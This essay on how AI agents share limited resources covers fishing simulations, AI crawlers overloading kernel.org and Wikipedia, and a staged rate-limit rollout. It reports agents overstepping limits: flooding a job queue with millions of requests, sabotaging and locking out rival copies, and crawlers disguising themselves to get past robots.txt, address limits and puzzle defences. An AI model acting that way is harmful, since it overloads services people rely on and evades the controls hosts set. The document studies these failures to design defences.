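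The best reply, from Tewolde and colleagues, is that prosocial instructions and training work only if users or model providers choose them, and competition gives both groups a reason not to. For example, when the fish in a lake are sick, an operator whose agent ignores the disease catches more than the others. Contracts and mediators can restrain selfish agents too, so the designer doesn't have to rely on every operator's goodwill.

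A group could also change its rules when something unexpected happens, as Ostrom's principle recommends. This shortens the period in which the wrong rule applies, but the group suffers losses until it acts, and a majority has to agree. Rehm describes the failures under scarcity as consistent with the theorem by Huang and colleagues, but they are weak evidence for it. The agents could write laws that adjusted to the lake's capacity, so their rules could have responded to the shortage. They wrote laws that would have reduced demand, but then voted them down.

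Agents that care about others still need rules. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper whose first authors, Huang and Truong, also worked on the theorem, argues that agents with good individual aims can still produce bad results as a group. For example, a fisher that wants the best for everyone has to know how much the others will catch.

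It is also unclear how reliably a designer can make agents care. Huang and colleagues instructed agents to maximise the group's welfare, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), which builds on the theorem. In a related test on the GovSim lake, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* told agents that they were on good or bad terms with each other. Groups on good terms generally did better than groups on bad terms. But compared with no description of relationships, friendly descriptions helped Llama-3.3-70B in several settings, made little difference to GPT-4.1, and had mixed effects on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B.

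Too much concern for others can also waste the resource. In Faulkner and colleagues' elections study, GPT-4o groups caught less in total under an appointed altruistic leader than under a prosocial one. Guo and colleagues' apple-picking agents harvested far less when they valued others' rewards above their own than when they all shared one reward. A designer who wants agents to care about the group should therefore tell each one to maximise the total, including its own share.

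## Moving from a simulation to a live shared service

In GovSim, five known agents fish the lake, and a program carries out and records each agent's catch. Anyone can send requests to a public website, often without identifying themselves, and nobody has agreed to a quota. Simulations can suggest how agents will behave under a rule, but not whether the owner of a live service can enforce it. The fullest evidence on enforcement comes from crawlers, which are programs that automatically copy web pages. Many crawlers apparently do this to collect training data for AI.

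### How crawlers overloaded a code archive

Kernel.org hosts the source code of Linux and a record of every change ("commit") developers have made to it. Anyone can copy ("clone") the whole history with one command, but crawlers request a separate web page for each commit, and the server has to build every page. Konstantin Ryabitsev's *Creepy crawlies* (2026) reports that building these pages fully occupies 14 processor cores at any given time. Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026) cites his figures of about 10 cores for cloning and 2.5 for legitimate browsing, out of roughly 90.

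The archive holds about 1.48 million Linux commits and 922 forks, which are near-identical copies of the project. A crawler that follows every link can therefore fetch the same commit hundreds of times. Borisov reports in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* that the commit pages get about 6 million requests a day, an average of about 4,200 a minute. But Ryabitsev, posting on social media as Ryabitsev-Prime, reported about 40,000 a minute across the site. The site stayed up, though crawlers were taking about a third of its capacity at the time.

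Wikipedia had the same problem earlier. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, April 2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers. Bots accounted for 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, so they caused more than three times as much of it per page view as people did. This is because people tend to read popular pages, which nearby data centres store, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages that have to come from the main data centre.

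Pressure from AI crawlers has continued. *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2026) reports that traffic from AI bots and crawlers almost quadrupled in 2025, while internet traffic as a whole grew by 19%. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, November 2026) describes crawlers slowing or crashing academic library sites.

This is congestion under open access. Cloning would put less load on kernel.org, but the crawler's operator would have to write a tool for that kind of site. In a comment on the Wikimedia article, Mueller suggests that companies prefer one tool that works everywhere. Using a general tool saves the operator some programming but leaves the host to handle the extra load.

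The case provides little evidence about capability, because most crawlers are simple programs that follow links. A more capable agent might notice that it could clone the archive, or be better at getting past the site's defences. The link to AI is also partly a guess. In the replies to Ryabitsev-Prime's post, one participant called AI training a best guess based on limited information.

### Why voluntary rules failed, and what replaced them

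Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but a crawler can ignore it. In the talk summary *Dr Strangebot* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), a Wikimedia engineer describes scrapers that ignore both the file and the site's policies.

Crawlers also disguise themselves as human visitors. In Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (2025), the owners of a small database examined two weeks of traffic records and found that only 15% of the traffic identified itself as automated. The rest looked like 700 to 900 people a minute, far more than the site could plausibly attract. Many crawlers send their requests through home internet connections, so each request seems to come from a different household.

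A crawler sends kernel.org three or four requests from an address and then never uses that address there again, as Ryabitsev-Prime explained in another post. At that rate, 6 million requests a day would take at least 1.5 million addresses. Limits on individual addresses therefore don't work. Graduated sanctions don't either, because the crawler would have stopped using the address by the time the site could send a warning.

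Kernel.org first blocked suspicious addresses and networks, but this became less effective as crawlers moved to home and mobile connections. It then installed Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle by trial and error before the page loads. This delays a person by a few seconds but makes a crawler use processor time repeatedly. Anubis stops about two thirds of the requests for commit pages. But crawlers began solving harder puzzles too, and Ryabitsev estimates that people make only about 2% of all requests, so even if every person gets through, about 94% of the requests that pass the puzzle are still automated.

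The puzzle has the same drawback as fines that destroy what they take, because nobody benefits from the processor time visitors use to solve it. Kernel.org now plans to offer fewer pages and limit resource-intensive operations for anonymous visitors, while leaving the data free to clone.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has tried to encourage users of its APIs (interfaces through which programs fetch data) to identify themselves by offering them higher request limits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) reproduces the foundation's announcement from March 2026, when about a third of API requests were unidentified. The foundation planned low limits for anonymous requests from March and higher ones for identified users from April. Bots approved by a wiki's community are exempt, and heavy users can pay for a separate service. By July, the foundation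 was charging companies such as Google and Meta and slowing down certain scrapers, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026).

It is too early to say how well this works. The problem was far from solved in May, since the foundation's targets for the following year included halving the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers and moving more commercial bots to the paid service (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

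The hosts may be partly to blame. A commenter on the Wikimedia article pointed out that the foundation hadn't offered a public bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Its policy limited crawlers to 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. If the 144 million files averaged just one megabyte each, a full copy would take almost a year and a half. A limit like this gives heavy users a reason to break it. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape content that is available in bulk, so better bulk downloads would remove only part of the load.

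### Agents that share queues, code and budgets

Language-model agents can also flood a service with requests. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500.

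This is closer to a test of harvesting skill than GovSim is, because an agent that can write such a program can send far more requests than one that can't. But Anthropic doesn't report how weaker and stronger models compared, or how often this happened.

Other experiments in the series do compare models. In one, 10 to 80 agents built a computer game in a shared code repository. Groups of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups merged most of their changes, but mainly because the agents stayed out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked in the same files and merged most of their changes.

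In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. Agents of every model sabotaged each other. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. But Mythos agents often locked the others out first, and on a live service the damage done before a truce also matters. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated.

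*Worse Together* examines whether each user should have a separate agent at all. Paliskara and colleagues tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. They simulated the token budget, where separate agents lost more than half of the score, and three other shared resources. In the merge queue, four users want their code changes accepted before a deadline but share one or two machines for testing them. In the clinic, 17 to 52 agents seek urgent appointments in a full calendar. In the personal assistant setting, agents share a food order or a booking. The table shows merge queue results as a percentage of the best possible score and clinic results as the percentage of patients handled successfully.

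| Shared resource | Model | One agent serves everyone | One agent per user, with messages | Separate agents with the best instructions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge queue | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% | 95% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% | 92% |

In the personal assistant setting, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

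Different remedies worked in different settings. For the token budget, adding an agent to direct the others improved the result at every team size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, this setup beat the single shared agent in groups of four and eight. The merge queue agents did better when told which changes mattered most and which one to drop. The clinic's agents needed a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere.

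For shared orders, putting one agent in charge of checkout did no better than rerunning the failed cases. But blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the failed cases for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% for a rerun.

Agents sometimes did better with less communication. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with about 70% for those that could. The agents without messaging still shared patient notes and a calendar, which may have been enough to coordinate.

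These results support using one coordinating agent where a single organisation controls access. They don't show that separate agents are greedy, since many failed by doing nothing, finishing too late or missing a message. The merge queue had only three scenarios, and the researchers tested the remedies only on Claude models. Paliskara and colleagues also acknowledge that not every service can have a coordinator. For example, web crawler operators don't have to let an agent appointed by kernel.org make their decisions.

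### Who sets the limits, and who answers for an agent

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, and the options for restraining agents differ in each. A university that runs all the agents on its computing cluster can change their instructions, appoint a coordinator or switch them off. If several companies' agents use one platform, the companies can agree on limits and on what happens to an agent that exceeds them, but none can reprogram another's agents. On the open web, a host can't rely on any agreement. It can still decide how much its own servers provide, but it may never find out whom it has refused.

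Limits therefore belong in the service, whichever setting applies, but responsibility must rest with someone outside it. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that people or organisations must answer for agents, because agents can change identity or return as copies. This requires records of what each agent did and which model it used. Törnberg also wants those affected to be able to challenge decisions and get an independent review.

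The Wikimedia Foundation already has a workable definition of an operator, which is anyone who deploys software that causes calls to its APIs. This includes people who run bots that somebody else wrote and people who write tools for others to run. The definition is useful because it identifies the person who can slow the software down, rather than the company that trained the model. Operators may not get around the limits, but this rule can't be enforced against an operator who stays hidden, so it makes sense to give identified users higher limits.

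Törnberg warns that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for artificial agents and proposes testing those principles on matched groups of agents. The owner of a service can run such a test on a small scale before opening the service to many agents.

### A rollout for 40 agents

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 ordinary requests a minute, and eight operators want to connect 40 agents. One operator has twelve agents and the others have four each. Without limits, each agent would make 25 requests a minute. Together, the agents would use the entire capacity, leaving none for people.

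**Estimating the safe load.** People make up to 200 requests a minute at busy times, and the owner keeps another 100 spare, which leaves 700 for agents. The owner should count work rather than requests, since some pages take far more work to build. If an ordinary request takes one unit of work and one request in ten takes five, the average is 1.4 units, and 700 units cover only 500 requests.

The service itself must cap the agents' total use at 700 units a minute and refuse anything above that, whatever the agents' instructions say. It should enforce the cap over intervals of a few seconds, or the agents could use the whole minute's allowance at once.

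Refusing requests also takes work. If all 40 agents asked 30 times a second, as Anthropic's did, they would send 72,000 requests a minute. Even if a refusal takes only 1% as much work as an ordinary request, the refusals would use more than 700 units and overload the service. A separate machine should therefore refuse requests before they reach the service. Each refusal should also specify how long the agent must wait before trying again, with the wait doubling each time. An agent that starts with a one-second wait then makes six attempts in the first minute instead of 1,800. The waits should vary randomly, because identical agents might otherwise all retry at once.

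**Limits should apply to accountable operators.** The owner sets aside 60 of the 700 units for unidentified users and gives each of the eight operators 80, so an operator gets no extra units by starting more copies of an agent. The operator with twelve agents gets fewer units per agent, but can ask for a larger share if it serves more people.

If only four operators are active, half of the 640 units would go unused, so the service should lend out unused units for a minute at a time. It should also announce any increase in capacity, since Ezaki and colleagues found that agents can leave recovered capacity unused. Lending unused quotas requires more care when the stock can run out, because the stock may regrow from what is left.

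**Testing with stronger agents and more copies.** The owner runs 40, 80 and 160 agents on a copy of the service, using the strongest model that operators could plausibly connect and telling some agents to serve only their own user's interests. Willis and colleagues offer similar tests with groups of up to 256. They found that selfish settings spread much further by imitation in large groups, so testing a group of four is not enough. The cap should hold in every test. The owner should also measure how much useful work gets done, how long people wait and whether a few agents take everything. Even twenty runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of more than 10%.

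The owner admits agents in stages, starting with 4 from different operators and then moving to 10, 20 and 40. Each stage lasts until the service has been through a busy period. The shared cap has to grow in proportion to the number of agents. At full size, the 40 identified agents share 640 units, or 16 each, so the first four should share 64. If they had all 640, they would never reach the limit, and the trial would show only how they behave when the resource is plentiful.

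**Decide in advance when to cut use.** After former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of him on Wikimedia's site. Network traffic doubled, and some connections were full for about an hour. Crawlers had already used up part of the reserve for such events. If people's requests doubled from 200 to 400 here, the total would reach 1,100. The owner can set automatic steps for this:

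| Total load (units per minute) | Limit for all agents |
|---|---|
| Up to 920 | 700 |
| Above 920 for ten seconds | 350 |
| Still above 920 a minute later | 0 |
| Below 550 for 15 minutes | One step back up |

The first cut brings the total down to 750. The threshold for restoring access is much lower than the one for cutting it, because each step of restoration can add as many as 350 units. Restoring access at 550 brings the total to at most 900, which is still safe. If the owner restored access at 900, the service could immediately be overloaded again. The Wikimedia Foundation similarly tells crawlers on some of its services to pause for at least 15 minutes after a server error, but it relies on them to comply.

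These steps should take effect without a vote or anyone's approval, though operators should be able to appeal afterwards. A resource that can run out needs a trigger based on the stock. On the lake, the five agents could be allowed to share only the stock above 50 tonnes. If the stock drops to 90 tonnes, each quota falls from 10 tonnes to 8, and the lake is full again the next month.
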